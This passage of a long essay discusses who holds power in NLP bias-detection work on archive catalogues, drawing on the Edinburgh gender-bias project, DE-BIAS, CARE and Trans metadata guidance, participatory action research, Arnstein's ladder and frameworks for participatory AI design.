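The last column is partly inference, because the team says more about whom it consulted than about who could have said no. Even so, the researchers clearly control the first four decisions and the archive controls the last two. The people described appear only in the final row, and only if they are alive or someone acts for them.

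Consultation changed the outcome at least once. In 2022 Havens and colleagues reported that they had added a category for omissions after archivists told them, in group interviews, that the records contained less information about women than about men. Omission became the most common label in its part of the list, and the team acknowledged that it wouldn't have known how much omissions mattered without the archivists. This is good evidence that asking staff was worthwhile, but not that staff could have insisted on a category the researchers disliked.

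Whoever merges the labels also has more power than the table suggests. The annotators had inconsistently used the category for gendered terms applied to mixed groups, so the researchers revised its definition while combining the labels, after the annotators had finished.

The archive has less power to refuse than it appears to have. The team chose the catalogue partly because its descriptions are free and public, and extracted them through a public interface. If the archive had declined to help, the researchers would have lost its expertise but could still have obtained the text. Withdrawal is also limited, because the archive and the team can each remove a name from their own copy but not from copies other people have already downloaded.

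Being allowed to refuse isn't enough if people don't understand what they are refusing. Moore learned this at the Proud Trust, a youth organisation in Manchester, where she worked with young lesbian and bisexual women on an allotment. She came to think that one of the organisation's first jobs was to teach young people how to participate, because only then could they meaningfully choose whether to take part. By this standard, an archivist can't meaningfully refuse a detection system until someone has explained what it does with a catalogue entry.

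### The same decisions in a company

Edinburgh is close to a best case, because the archive already wanted to change its descriptions when the researchers arrived. In *Advancing Data Equity*, Cunningham, Shao and colleagues (2025) studied less favourable conditions by surveying 47 people in the United States who work with language data, then holding a discussion with five of them.

One of the five, a language engineer, said that annotators sometimes help decide how a project measures success, but that on other projects managers or clients decide. She had spent about two years as an annotator herself, and remembered deadlines mattering much more than the quality of the data. She also pointed out that finding bias can cost a company money and damage its reputation, which gives it a reason not to look. The group made a similar point about diversity, saying that a company first works out how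 to get the most data for the least money.

In Cunningham and colleagues' survey, 68% of respondents said they judged annotation work by quality and only 32% by speed, the lowest figure for any of the five main options. The claim that speed comes first therefore rests largely on one person's account, although people can sincerely name quality as the goal and still work to a deadline. It is more worrying that only 23% of respondents had worked on reducing bias in training data, while about 77% had collected or annotated it.

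Outside communities had little part in many projects. Nineteen of the 47 respondents hadn't considered involving people from a range of backgrounds in producing data. One person explained that the data "is usually already collected" by the time they start work. But more than four in five respondents thought it at least fairly feasible to involve outside communities in annotation. If they are right, the main obstacle is that nobody with the authority to make this part of the job has done so.

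These figures aren't about companies alone, because the sample includes academics as well as people in industry. Two of the five people in the discussion were academic researchers. The team also recruited through networks concerned with fairness in AI, so a broader sample might well have shown even less work on bias.

The two settings probably differ most in who can refuse. An Edinburgh archivist can ignore a flag without much risk, but a company annotator on a short contract who thinks a category is wrong has little bargaining power. Edinburgh's hired annotators were in a somewhat similar position because each worked for only 72 hours over eight weeks, though they earned £18.52 an hour, nearly twice the minimum wage.

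### Starting from the margins and weighing everyone equally

The Edinburgh method's instructions to begin from minoritised people and to weigh every group's insights equally seem to conflict.

The argument for beginning with minoritised people comes from Harding. People who design a system build their own interests and values into it, and these are hard to notice from the inside because they look like common sense. Anyone who wants to understand them, and how they shape the system, should therefore start from the lives of people who had no part in the design. This is an argument about where to begin an inquiry, so it doesn't follow that the people at the margins are right about every catalogue entry.

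Read this way, the two instructions can work together, with the first guiding which questions researchers ask and the second how they treat the answers. A participant in the workshop described a painting of a married couple whose records contained far more about the husband. His records and the title "Mrs" made it possible to identify the wife, who had brought a good deal of money to the marriage. That money had allowed the couple to build up a substantial art collection. Starting from the wife leads researchers to ask what she contributed, a question the records' focus on her husband would not prompt. But the answer came from her husband's papers and from professional knowledge of how to use them. A researcher who discounted the archivist's insight because archivists hold power would have missed it.

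This solution has a practical weakness, because researchers can only weigh the insights they have gathered. In 2020 the Edinburgh team gathered insights from archive staff and its own members, so weighing them equally would still have given no weight to visitors or to the people described. Starting with minoritised people therefore takes time and money early in a project, before the researchers have settled on their categories.

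The solution also fails when two minoritised people want different things. Edinburgh's archive holds records in which a person calls themselves a "Highland traveler". A present-day member of the community considered the term derogatory and asked the archive to use "Gypsy Roma Traveler" instead. Harding's argument can't settle this, since both people belong to a group that had no part in designing the catalogue, and giving their views equal weight produces a tie.

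The workshop participants agreed that it was best to include as many terms as possible and explain them, although they disliked how "clunky-looking" the entries would become. A detection system has less room for this compromise than a catalogue entry, because it has to either flag a phrase or leave it alone. The instruction to weigh insights equally doesn't specify who decides when they conflict. A project that expects such conflicts should name that person in advance and give anyone overruled a way to object.

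## Accounting for people who cannot take part

An archivist can dispute a flag, but the person an entry describes usually can't. Many of the people in Edinburgh's catalogue died long ago. Some are unnamed, like the woman one description calls only Picasso's "mistress", and some who are alive may not know that the archive holds anything about them. Many of the cataloguers have left, so nobody can ask them what they meant by a phrase. Havens and colleagues call such people "unavailable stakeholders" and tell researchers who can't work with them to study how the text came about instead. At Edinburgh this meant writing a data biography and a data statement, and researching old cataloguing standards. The archive also has a take-down policy for people who object to what it holds about them.

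### What the substitutes can show

A data biography records who owns a dataset, who collected it, and where, when, why and how they did so. Havens and colleagues took the idea from Heather Krause, who published an introduction to it in 2019. The first version they wrote for the Edinburgh catalogue, from 2020, has no separate entry for "how", so the last row below draws on their data statement.

| Question | Edinburgh's answer | What remained unknown |
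|---|---|---|
| Where did the text come from? | Cataloguers drew on the items, the papers that came with them and outside authorities | Which of these sources a particular phrase came from |
| Who produced it? | Staff, interns and volunteers, sometimes using notes by the original collectors | Who most of these people were |
| Why? | To help researchers find historical sources; donors had their own reasons for what they kept | Many of the donors' reasons |
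| When? | Dated descriptions run from the 19th century to the 21st | The age of the undated ones, in an archive that began in the 16th century |
| How? | People typed some descriptions directly and copied others from paper | When the archive stopped writing on paper |

The dates are probably the most useful of these answers, because they let a reviewer tell a Victorian cataloguer's phrase from one that a colleague wrote last year. At the workshop on the trained models, one archivist wanted to separate recent wording from wording the archive had inherited. Another said the task was "about dating descriptions and not overwriting them".

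Dates also let researchers look up past standards. The team planned to match each dated description with the cataloguing rules of its time, then search for offensive terms that those rules had approved. A match would suggest that a cataloguer who wrote "Jewish Question" was following the Library of Congress, although it wouldn't show what the cataloguer thought of the term. The plan had a large gap because the archive adopted its current international standard only around 2017, and in 2020 the team still had to find out which library standards came before it. Standards also explain official terms better than free prose, since no rule required anyone to write that Dr Anderson's return to medicine "just wasn't to be".

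A data statement serves a different reader, the developer who has to judge whether a dataset suits a new system. Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, proposed nine headings for it:

- why the curators chose these texts
- the variety of language
- the speakers
- the annotators
- the situation in which people spoke or wrote
- the genre and topic
- the quality of any recordings
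- anything else that matters
- the data statements of any earlier datasets that this one reuses

"Data Statements for Natural Language Processing" (Bender and Friedman, 2018) uses "speaker" for whoever produced the language, even in writing, so the speaker in a catalogue is the cataloguer. Bender and Friedman ask for the age, gender, ethnicity, native language and social class of speakers and annotators, but they have no heading for the people a text is about. This is a little surprising, because their definition of a stakeholder includes people who are affected by a system they don't use. A team working on a catalogue could describe these people under the heading for other information, but adding a separate heading would be better.

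The Edinburgh researchers had little information even about their dataset's speakers, the archive's past cataloguers. In their data statement, they inferred from the archive's location that these cataloguers were most likely English, Irish, Scottish, British or European. Bender and Friedman think gaps like this are worth publishing, because readers who know that information is missing won't assume that the dataset represents everyone.

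Only the take-down policy lets people outside the project change anything. They can ask the archive to remove or anonymise what it holds about them or someone they are connected to. But they have to know the entry exists, and a dead person needs a living relative or friend who cares enough to write in. The policy doesn't cover rewording, so it doesn't help someone who wants a fairer description.

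None of these substitutes counts as consent from the people described or gives them a say in the research. A data biography might show that a donor wrote a description in 1890, but not whether the person described would have objected. Researchers can complete both documents without consulting anybody.

### The "Highland traveler"

Living people sometimes object to the words that the dead chose for themselves. In the dispute over "Highland traveler", the person in the records had chosen the term, but a present-day member of the community found it derogatory and wanted "Gypsy Roma Traveler" instead. The archivist who recalled the case at the workshop asked whether the decision belonged to "the current community" or to "the person whose own voice it is".

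An archivist colleague gave a similar example. Trans people in the past described themselves with terms that are now offensive, but the archivist still wanted those terms in the catalogue as examples of "trans history or gender non-conformity".

One reason to keep the word is that the dead person chose it. It is evidence of how they saw themselves, or at least of how they presented themselves to others, and replacing it would give them an identity they may never have heard of. The modern term also covers several groups, so using it alone would omit the fact that this person came from the Highlands. But people often describe themselves in the words their society offers, so a self-description doesn't prove that the person liked the term.

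The living community has a claim because its members may come across the word while looking for their own history, and other readers may pick it up from a catalogue they trust and use it to describe the community. An archive that prints the term without comment appears to approve of it.

Future readers need to find and understand the entry. Someone who searches for the modern term will miss an entry that contains only the old one, but a historian studying how Travellers named themselves needs the old term. Nobody can predict which words those readers will find acceptable. One participant pointed out that "mistress" had become offensive over time, while "queer" had become more acceptable. Another asked what archivists should do if something they write now offends people in 20 years.

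The participants' compromise was to keep several terms and explain them. An entry could quote "Highland traveler" as the person's own words, add "Gypsy Roma Traveler" as the term now in use, and say why both are there, so that readers could find it under either name. But the person who asked for the change wouldn't get it, because the offensive term would still be in the entry. Havens and colleagues accept that one community may consider another's preferred remedy harmful. The participants also worried that such entries would be "difficult to read", and writing the explanations would take time that archivists don't have.

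*Don't Erase, Inform! Detecting and Contextualizing Harmful Language in Cultural Heritage Collections* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Liartis and colleagues, 2025) describes DE-BIAS, a European project that built a vocabulary of 687 contentious terms in English, German, Dutch, French and Italian, and a tool that looks for them in catalogues. Europeana, a website that brings together the collections of more than 3,200 institutions, highlights the terms on an item's page and shows an explanation from the vocabulary, but leaves the original description unchanged. The editors aimed for explanations that a pupil in the first years of secondary school could read.

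Each explanation applies to many entries, so it can cover why a word offends but not that a particular person chose it. An archivist would have to add that by hand. The team also considered adding modern terms to descriptions so that more people could find them, but left this for later research because the right term depends on the context.

### How much authority a community gets

Heritage bodies often turn to living communities as proxies for the people they can't reach. Three well-known sets of guidance give those communities quite different powers.

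Under the Trans Metadata Collective's *Metadata Best Practices for Trans and Gender Diverse Resources* (2022), if a person has said how they identify, their preference overrides every other recommendation. The document recommends that cataloguers keep the terms a community uses, including slurs that people apply to themselves, explain them where readers will meet them, and make clear whether a word comes from the source or from a later cataloguer. If a history uses "transgender" for people who identified as transsexual, it suggests considering both terms as subject headings, much as the Edinburgh participants would. It advises against using software to replace terms in batches, but accepts software as an aid to finding descriptions that need attention.

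Living authors have real power here, because a request from an author is enough to change the shared library record of their name. Cataloguers should also leave out any former name under which the author never published. Communities have less power. Institutions should pay the people they consult, accept that some terms may have to stay out of public view, and "ideally" let a community say first whether it wants this kind of description at all, but nothing obliges them to do so. The dead can be represented only through their own surviving words, which would help considerably in the "Highland traveler" case.

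*The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020) sets out four principles that give authority to peoples: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Authority to control is the most demanding. According to Sunawi's *CARE Principles*, it means that Indigenous peoples have the right to govern how others collect, access and use their data, including their languages. The principles respond to the open data movement. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance argues in *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* that this movement promotes sharing while ignoring differences in power and history. The Edinburgh team chose its text partly because it was free and public. Under CARE, researchers should reconsider this kind of reason when the data concern Indigenous people.

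Under CARE, documentation should also cover more than Edinburgh's does. In Imperial College London's version, *Introducing the CARE Principles*, a dataset's documentation should acknowledge where the data came from, what they were for, and any limits on later use, including questions of consent. A data biography could easily include a section on these points, which would be useful whenever a model or a labelled dataset moves to another institution.

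A people outlasts its members, so it can exercise authority over records of the dead in a way that scattered individuals can't. But it needs a recognised way of making decisions, which many Indigenous nations have and trans people across Europe and North America do not. CARE also leaves a problem when an ancestor's words differ from the people's present wishes. Neither set of guidance deals with Scottish Travellers, but if we extend them to the "Highland traveler", they conflict. The Trans Metadata Collective emphasises self-description, which favours the dead person's term, while CARE emphasises collective control, which favours the living community's term, provided that the community as a whole agrees with the member who wrote in.

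The DE-BIAS project promised marginalised communities "the space and agency" to change how institutions had described cultural objects, according to the European Heritage Hub's *DE-BIAS* page. In 12 sessions, more than 60 community members and allies suggested terms, criticised descriptions and revised explanations. In some countries, the project paid individual participants around €200 to €300 for this work. In others, the money went to a workshop organiser or to a community member whom the project employed for longer.

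The final decisions stayed with the project and the institutions. Beirigo and Groot (2024), in *Community Interactions*, report a heated argument at a German workshop over words of Yiddish origin such as "Mischpoke" (roughly, family or clan). Some participants thought the words were discriminatory in German, while others thought they enriched the language. The group couldn't agree, so the project decided to include the words with a description of the dispute and discuss them again with different people. It had not yet decided about "Mädel", an ordinary word for a girl that the Nazis used in the name of their girls' league. Flagging it might have produced too many false alarms.

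Institutions that use the tool through a shared cataloguing service keep "full control" over how they use the results, so a community can get a word into the vocabulary and still see no change in a particular catalogue. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues also acknowledge that they lacked the time and money to have communities check every theme in every language. The participants had real influence over the explanations but could not veto the descriptions. Whether that counts as participation depends on how much control participation requires, a question that participatory action research tries to answer.

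### Who may speak for a group

Even a project that gives a community full authority has to decide who belongs to that community and who represents it. In DE-BIAS, these representatives were often heritage professionals. The project's workshop at the Victoria and Albert Museum in London involved seven museum staff, all members of the museum's LGBTQ working group. The first German workshop drew mainly on Jewish professionals in film heritage and media. The second included people from museums, archives, research centres and student associations, some of whom weren't Jewish. Jewish participants welcomed the mix because some were wary of dividing the group into Jews and non-Jews.

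People who know both the community and the catalogue can work quickly and suggest changes that an institution can make, but they are also more likely than other community members to share the institution's habits. When such a group prefers explaining old terms to replacing them, some of that preference may come from professional training. In the Dutch workshops, nine or ten people of Surinamese descent with varied jobs and education also preferred explanation, which gives some reassurance that training is not the only reason. Beirigo and Groot warn, however, that another group might have led to different findings, and that people living in Suriname might differ a great deal from those in the Netherlands.

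A Belgian project tested this sort of difference more directly, using photographs held at KU Leuven that Flemish Franciscan missionaries took in Congo. A team under the historian Donatien Dibwe, of the University of Lubumbashi, showed a selection to people in five places in the region where the missionaries had worked, and wrote up what they said. In workshops in Antwerp, ten Belgians of Congolese descent, mostly second or third generation, then compared these interviews and the Franciscans' own captions with what they saw in the pictures. When they disagreed about an image, they preferred to leave the question open and publish it anyway. This is a better use of proxies than a vote, because it keeps the views of people near the place separate from those of people who grew up in Belgium. However, neither group can say what a villager photographed in the 1920s thought of the missionary who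 took the picture.

The Trans Metadata Collective sets a stricter standard for proxies. It says that consulting binary trans men and women isn't enough for a collection about non-binary people, and that white trans people alone can't represent a particular cultural community. Its own guidance partly meets this standard. Eight of the nine named authors describe themselves as trans, non-binary or gender variant, but all nine worked or studied at North American institutions and six describe themselves as white. Recognising the limits of their perspectives, the founders put out a public call, and more than a hundred professionals responded. Some contributors kept their names off the document because being outed could put them in danger. An archive that insists on named representatives will therefore miss some of the people with the most at stake.

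Groups also overlap. Adolpho, Bailund and colleagues wrote *Best Practices for Queer Metadata* for queer people in general, with more than 800 reviewers, but they tell cataloguers to follow the smaller trans group's guidance on trans material if the two sets of guidance conflict. They gave priority to the people with the most specific connection to the material, and an archive could apply the same principle to Travellers.

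Even a proxy with a close connection to a person is not the same as that person. At one of the German workshops, participants reviewed biographies of Jewish filmmakers on Filmportal, a database of German cinema. Some entries said that a person had "died" in a concentration camp, but the group thought they should say "murdered". Others left out the person's Jewish origins, or mentioned them so late that the persecution seemed unexplained. The group listed about 20 biographies to update. But participants also asked whether it was presumptuous to stress a Jewish identity that many of these people may not have considered important until the Nazis forced it on them. As a compromise, the group agreed to revise the biographies of historical figures and leave those of living filmmakers unchanged.

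The compromise is awkward because it changes only the biographies of people who can't object. It is easier to defend when a change corrects a fact, such as replacing "died" with "murdered", which requires evidence about the death more than anyone's permission. Deciding how prominent to make a person's Jewishness is harder to defend because it makes a claim about who they were, and the best evidence for that is what they said or wrote themselves. Beirigo and Groot acknowledge that the compromise needs continued reflection.

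The authority a proxy needs should depend on what the archive plans to do. One community member's objection is reason enough to add a note to the "Highland traveler" entry, because a note leaves the old wording in place and the archive can revise it later. Replacing the term would need much wider agreement, particularly in a cataloguing system that doesn't keep earlier versions. In either case, the entry's history should record who asked for the change, their connection to the person described, and whether anyone else in the community disagreed.

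## Sharing decisions through participatory action research

In participatory action research (PAR), the people affected by a problem help to choose the research question, gather and interpret the evidence, and act on the results. This is a higher standard than finding a good proxy for the people in an archive's catalogue and paying that person for a day of workshops, since the archive could do both and still make every decision itself. The Edinburgh method recommends PAR for studying power relations wherever feasible.

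### Where PAR comes from

PAR grew out of adult education and social movements, mostly outside universities. *Participatory action research* (Wakeford and Sanchez Rodriguez, 2018) traces much of it to Paulo Freire, a Brazilian educator who had been poor and hungry as a child. Only people who could read and write were allowed to vote in Brazil, which excluded most of the poor. Freire set up weekly "cultural circles" in which adults learned to read and also discussed power and social justice. He expected the teachers to learn too. A city-dweller teaching subsistence farmers, for example, could learn how they coped with the same difficulties year after year.

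The Colombian sociologist Orlando Fals Borda drew on Freire's work and coined the term "participatory action research". Some of his academic colleagues considered his contacts with peasant movements subversive. In Tanzania in the early 1970s, the Finnish researcher Marja-Liisa Swantz developed a similar approach with students and villagers. A 1978 meeting in Cartagena, Colombia, agreed that the research problem should come from the community, whose members should take part in the whole process and benefit from the results. Few NLP projects would meet these principles. The meeting also agreed that participation makes research more accurate. This is plausible where local people know things that outsiders have missed, but it needs checking in each project.

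In a 1995 speech in Atlanta, Fals Borda told researchers not to monopolise their knowledge and to share results in a form that people could understand and even enjoy. Bias-detection projects could easily fail to do this, since a table of F1 scores means little to most of the people a catalogue describes.

Early PAR also overlooked women. Patricia Maguire's 1987 book *Doing Participatory Research* criticised it for centring on men's experiences. According to Participatory Methods' *Feminisms, intersectionality, and participatory research*, she later wrote that words such as "people", "the oppressed" and "the community" had made gender invisible. Other critics made the same point about race. A project that consults "archive staff" or "the Traveller community" can repeat the mistake if it hears only from managers or from the community's best-known spokesmen.

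### The cycle, and what falls short of it

PAR runs in repeated cycles of action and reflection. Suppose some Travellers think that an archive's catalogue demeans their families. One cycle might go like this:

1. **Question.** The Travellers and the archivists agree on what to find out, such as which entries use derogatory terms and who chose those terms.
2. **Inquiry.** They search the catalogue together, and some of the Travellers interview older relatives about the words their families used.
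3. **Action.** They add notes to entries, or ask a standards board to change a subject heading.
4. **Review.** Some months later they check whether the entries are better and whether the notes have caused new problems, then choose the next question.

A bias-detection system might help with the inquiry if the catalogue is too large to search by hand. The group could also decide that a list of search terms is enough.

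Interviews are more limited than participatory action research (PAR), because the researcher usually writes the questions and decides what the answers mean. In user testing, people try out a system whose purpose somebody else has already decided. Participatory design goes further by letting people without technical training help to design the system. It began in Scandinavia around 1980, when trade unions wanted workers to have a say in the technology they would use. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes it from PAR, in which people help to produce research rather than a technology. In practice the two overlap, and a PAR project can include interviews if the participants helped to plan them.

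Wakeford and Sanchez Rodriguez classify research by who sets the agenda and whose knowledge counts. They reserve the name PAR for projects whose agenda comes at least partly from the people concerned. In patient involvement in Britain's National Health Service, for example, professionals and other people learn from each other but the institution sets the agenda, so they call it participatory research.

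The Edinburgh project mostly fits the description of participatory research. One could argue that it was participatory action research, because archive staff had noticed gender bias before the researchers arrived and so partly set the agenda. That argument holds only if the people concerned are the archivists rather than the women in the records.

### When to start

Participants can influence a project most before anyone has decided to build anything. Delgado and colleagues examined 80 research papers that reported using participatory methods to design AI systems. Only eight of the projects involved people in shaping the system's scope and purpose, and none let them rule out AI as a solution. The absence of projects that let people rule out AI is partly a result of how the team chose its papers, because a project that dropped AI at a community's request would probably not have become a paper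 about designing an AI system. That selection less easily explains why so few projects involved people in shaping scope and purpose.

The problem is older than AI. Arnstein had advised the US government's Model Cities programme for poor neighbourhoods on citizen participation before writing *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). The paper describes a public meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, about a proposal for federal money. Local parents asked why residents had not helped write it. The director replied that it was only a request for planning funds, and that residents would be deeply involved once the money arrived.

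Research grants can also force NLP teams to define a project before they have properly consulted the people it may affect. In *Participatory Design for Positive Impact*, Wilson, Howcroft and colleagues (2025) look back on three of their own projects in Scotland. One, Equally Safe Online, is working with organisations that combat online abuse of women to develop categories for labelling it. Three organisations helped with the proposal, but the funding timetable still forced the team to settle much of the topic and scope before real engagement could begin. Wilson and colleagues advise researchers to talk to the people a project may affect, even if only informally, before finalising its objectives.

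### Whom to recruit

The people easiest to reach are often not those with the most at stake. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, reviewed how 37 AI projects recruited participants and also interviewed five researchers about their experience. A project can count more than once in most rows of this table.

| What the review recorded | Number of projects |
|---|---|
| Who started the recruitment | Researchers, 24; participants, 5; no clear line between the two, 4; unclear for at least one group, 6 |
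| Who took part (three of the review's six groups) | People who use the system, 24; people who create or label its data, 23; people about whom it makes decisions, 14 |
| How the project found them | Through organisations, 22; through advertising, media and online platforms, 17; through personal networks, 10; at events, 6 |
| Whether the project explained its recruitment for every group | Yes, 17; no, 20 |

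The 37 projects involved people subject to a system's decisions much less often than they involved its users or the people who create its data. In a catalogue project, the people described are the closest equivalent to those subject to a system's decisions.

The published accounts probably understate how much recruitment depends on whom researchers already know. Only ten projects reported using personal networks, but all five interviewees relied on them heavily. Kim and colleagues chose the five from researchers they already knew, so this is weak evidence about the whole field. But it fits with Delgado and colleagues' finding that project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects they studied. One of their interviewees described the method as "just talk to some of your friends".

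Approaching strangers is slower and often fails. One interviewee told Kim and colleagues about a close colleague who emailed dozens of local charities without starting any collaborations. Projects rarely publish failures like this, although a refusal can show which communities distrust researchers. Kim and colleagues recommend recording who refused, which personal contacts helped and where the funding came from. A catalogue project should also record whom it left out and why, as the Edinburgh team did in its published answers about power.

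Working through an organisation saves time but gives its managers influence over who takes part. Equally Safe Online first dealt only with the heads of its partner organisations, and more junior staff joined later. Maguire's criticism applies too, because the head of a charity may know less about daily abuse than the person who answers its phone.

### What to pay

Researchers get salaries and publications from a project, so they should expect to pay the people who help them. Arnstein quotes a woman in a heavily surveyed neighbourhood who complained that the interviewer earned $3 an hour "and my washing doesn't get done that day". Some residents were already demanding fees for interviews.

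Organisations also have costs. One of Kim and colleagues' interviewees said that a community group needs money for its staff and for coordination, as well as for the participants. Equally Safe Online counted its partner organisations' time as a contribution in kind, and paid other organisations that took part. Counting time as a contribution can make sense for a partner that helped plan the project, but it's hard on a small charity, which has to find those hours elsewhere.

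Paying participants doesn't give them a say in decisions. Arnstein reports that some mayors boasted in private of hiring militant Black leaders to silence them. Researchers should therefore agree with participants on what they will earn and, separately, on what they will decide, and make clear that they can criticise the system without losing the money.

### What participants may decide

All 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues studied let participants influence the user interface, but only eight let them influence technical choices such as the type of model, its objective or its decision threshold. In a bias-detection system, the threshold is how confident the model must be before it flags a passage. Lowering it catches more biased wording but produces more false flags. People can compare these two kinds of error without understanding the mathematics behind the score. An archivist who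 would have to check the extra flags and a Traveller who would have to live with a missed insult might well choose different thresholds.

People also need to know their options. Arnstein describes surveys in which poor mothers asked for small playgrounds more than anything else. Most of them didn't know what else was possible, and she thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was an option. Similarly, readers asked which words a catalogue should flag may not realise that a system could also look for missing information about women.

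Technical explanations can keep people from seeing that they have a choice. In Providence, Rhode Island, Black residents noticed that a plan put four playgrounds in the white part of a neighbourhood and two in the Black part, although the population was evenly divided. An official answered with a long account of costs per square foot and available land. Most residents didn't understand it, and they approved the plan. Government observers at the meeting could see that fairer options existed within the budget.

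### How people can leave or refuse

Before they join, participants should know how they can leave. Wilson and colleagues let everyone withdraw at any time. In a second project, to plan a careers-advice chatbot, three of the 23 staff on the panel dropped out. The researchers take this low number as a sign that taking part wasn't intrusive. They may be right, but the panel members worked for the careers service that helped fund the research, and some may have felt they ought to stay.

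Leaving the project is more complicated once participants have labelled text. A team can delete a person's labels from its dataset, but a model already trained on them keeps what it learned unless the team retrains it without them. The agreement should specify whether the team will delete the labels, retrain the model or do both, and up to what date.

A whole community may also refuse. In *Guiding Principles for Participatory Design-inspired Natural Language Processing*, Caselli, Cibin and colleagues (2021) argue that researchers must accept this risk, even if a refusal prevents or interrupts the project. Grants make this difficult. Wilson and colleagues observe that funders want detailed plans long before researchers meet a community, so it's easier to plan no engagement than to plan to engage a community that might refuse.

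### Arnstein's ladder

Arnstein's ladder ranks participation on eight rungs by how much power citizens have over the result. She drew her examples from American housing and anti-poverty programmes. The examples below apply her definitions to a catalogue.

| Rung | What citizens can do | A catalogue example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Lend their names to other people's plans | A community leader joins an advisory board that never sees the labels |
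| 2. Therapy | Attend sessions meant to correct them | The archive invites people who complain to a talk on why old wording is harmless |
| 3. Informing | Hear what will happen | A web page announces the detection system |
| 4. Consultation | Give opinions that others may ignore | A survey asks readers which terms offend them |
| 5. Placation | Advise, while others decide | Two Travellers sit on a committee where staff can outvote them |
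| 6. Partnership | Negotiate with those in power | A community group and the archive must both approve the labels |
| 7. Delegated power | Hold most of the votes | Travellers form the majority on the panel that approves the labels |
| 8. Citizen control | Run the programme | A community archive commissions and manages its own system |

Arnstein's ladder of participation has eight rungs. She called the two lowest non-participation, the next three tokenism, and the top three citizen power. She acknowledged that the ladder was a simplification, because real programmes might need 150 rungs and the powerful don't all want the same thing, nor do the powerless.

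A project's rung on Arnstein's ladder doesn't show how good its results will be. In Denver, planners assumed that poor residents who paid high prices at local shops needed lessons in how to spend money. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit, offered advice and cashed welfare cheques. The two sides agreed to create new sources of credit instead of offering lessons. Arnstein counts this as consultation, but the residents' explanation changed the plan more than a seat on a committee might have.

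### A scale for AI projects

Delgado and colleagues judge a project's aims, scope, participants and methods separately, placing each at one of four levels. This table shortens their wording.

| | Consult | Include | Collaborate | Own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why involve people? | To improve the user's experience | To match the system to people's values | To discuss the system's features | To shape its scope and purpose |
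| What is on the table? | The interface | The data, including labels | The overall design | Whether and why to build it |
| Who takes part? | People the team recruits for one-off feedback | People the team recruits for their expertise | People the community chooses | People the community chooses, in a central role throughout |
| What form does it take? | Questionnaires and interviews | Group discussions with the team | Continuing joint design and decisions | Participants decide how participation will work |

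This is more informative than the ladder for a project that gives people a lot of control over one thing and none over another. Delgado and colleagues don't think every project should aim for the right-hand column. Most of the 80 projects they studied were near the left. In 68 of them, participants gave their preferences or values through methods such as surveys, interviews and role-play, and 57 of those 68 consulted participants only once.

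### Nine principles for language projects

Caselli and colleagues offer advice for running a project rather than a way to grade it. Their nine principles are, in brief:

1. Participatory design involves both consensus and conflict, and researchers and communities learn from each other.
2. Design is disorderly and never quite finished. People imagine how they will use a tool before it exists, and change it after delivery.
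3. A community isn't always there at the start, and may form during the project.
4. Language data come from people, and researchers shouldn't treat the two as separate.
5. Involving a community is different from scraping its text. It requires respect, reciprocity and a clear account of how the team will use the data.
6. Designers should never stop designing, and should plan from the start for the community to adapt the system.
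7. Text is a means of serving people's needs, not an end in itself.
8. The line between consent and intrusion is thin. Researchers should assume neither expertise nor ignorance, and should accept a refusal.
9. Researchers have to balance their own goals, their funders' interests and local politics.

The third principle suits an archive particularly well, because the descendants of the people in a catalogue may have no contact with one another until someone invites them to a meeting. The fourth needs extending because it is about the people who produce language. In a catalogue those are the cataloguers, so a team could follow the principle exactly and still ignore the people described.

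Caselli and colleagues based the principles on their own experience, mostly in Europe, and developed six of them from two invented stories. In one story, a researcher uses the language model GPT-3 to write programmes for a village radio station in Romania. The model can't use the villagers' Ukrainian dialect and produces negative stereotypes about them. Caselli and colleagues also searched the field's main archive for the word "community" and found 100 papers. Only nine described any engagement with a community of speakers, and none gave its members an active part in designing the system, though a search for one word will miss some relevant work.

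### Trying both on three projects

Wilson and colleagues applied the scale and the principles to their three projects. The third, a pilot with the National Museum of Scotland, collected conversations in Scottish Gaelic about museum exhibits as a first step towards a Gaelic chatbot. The team rated the pilot's aim as "consult" and the aim of Equally Safe Online as "collaborate". They rated the careers chatbot's aim as "own" because the careers service's staff defined what the chatbot should do. All three projects reached only "include" on who took part.

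The careers project shows two weaknesses in the scale. Its staff panel took part in a Delphi study, answering several rounds of anonymous questionnaires. Questionnaires normally count as consultation, but the panel used these to reach its own decisions, so the researchers couldn't place the method in any column. They also acknowledge that the staff's ownership didn't extend to the chatbot's potential users, who are young people. The project would score very differently if the researchers rated it by young people's influence.

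Equally Safe Online is the most relevant project to biased language because the organisations helped decide what counts as abuse. An earlier project in the same field took its categories entirely from previous NLP research. Wilson and colleagues say that participants drive the new categories, but after two years the project had no finished dataset or experiments, and participants had not yet helped design the models.

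The researchers conclude that the scale is useful for planning and the principles for continuing reflection, and they recommend using both as flexible guides. This advice is sensible, although they were rating their own work. All of them thought participation had improved their projects, but the communities had not yet received the planned benefits.

### Two detection projects on the scale

The Edinburgh archivists' role in developing the system was mostly "include", because the team recruited them for their expertise and what they said in interviews and workshops influenced the labels but not the model. This is close to placation on Arnstein's ladder, since the archivists could advise but the researchers decided. A single rating for the whole project would be misleading, because the archivists have much more power over how the archive uses the flags, while visitors and the people described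 had little or none at any stage.

A project on feminicide, the gender-related killing of women, gave its participants a larger role. In several countries, activists keep their own records of these deaths because government data are inadequate, and they find many cases in news reports. For *Feminicide and counterdata production*, D'Ignazio, Cruxên and colleagues (2022) interviewed activists from ten such projects in six countries and found that the activists' approach to data centred on care, memory and justice. Catherine D'Ignazio also co-wrote *Data Feminism*.

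In *Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML*, Suresh, Movva and colleagues (2022) set out to use feminist and participatory methods from the start, instead of correcting a finished system. They worked with activists to design and pilot a model that detects news articles about feminicide. They built the training data in rounds, which let them question whose deaths the term should cover. According to *Human-Centered Computing and Feminicide Counterdata Science*, the wider collaboration drew on 21 interviews with groups that monitor gender-based violence and on design sessions with activists. It produced two AI tools that help activists filter news reports and record information about cases.

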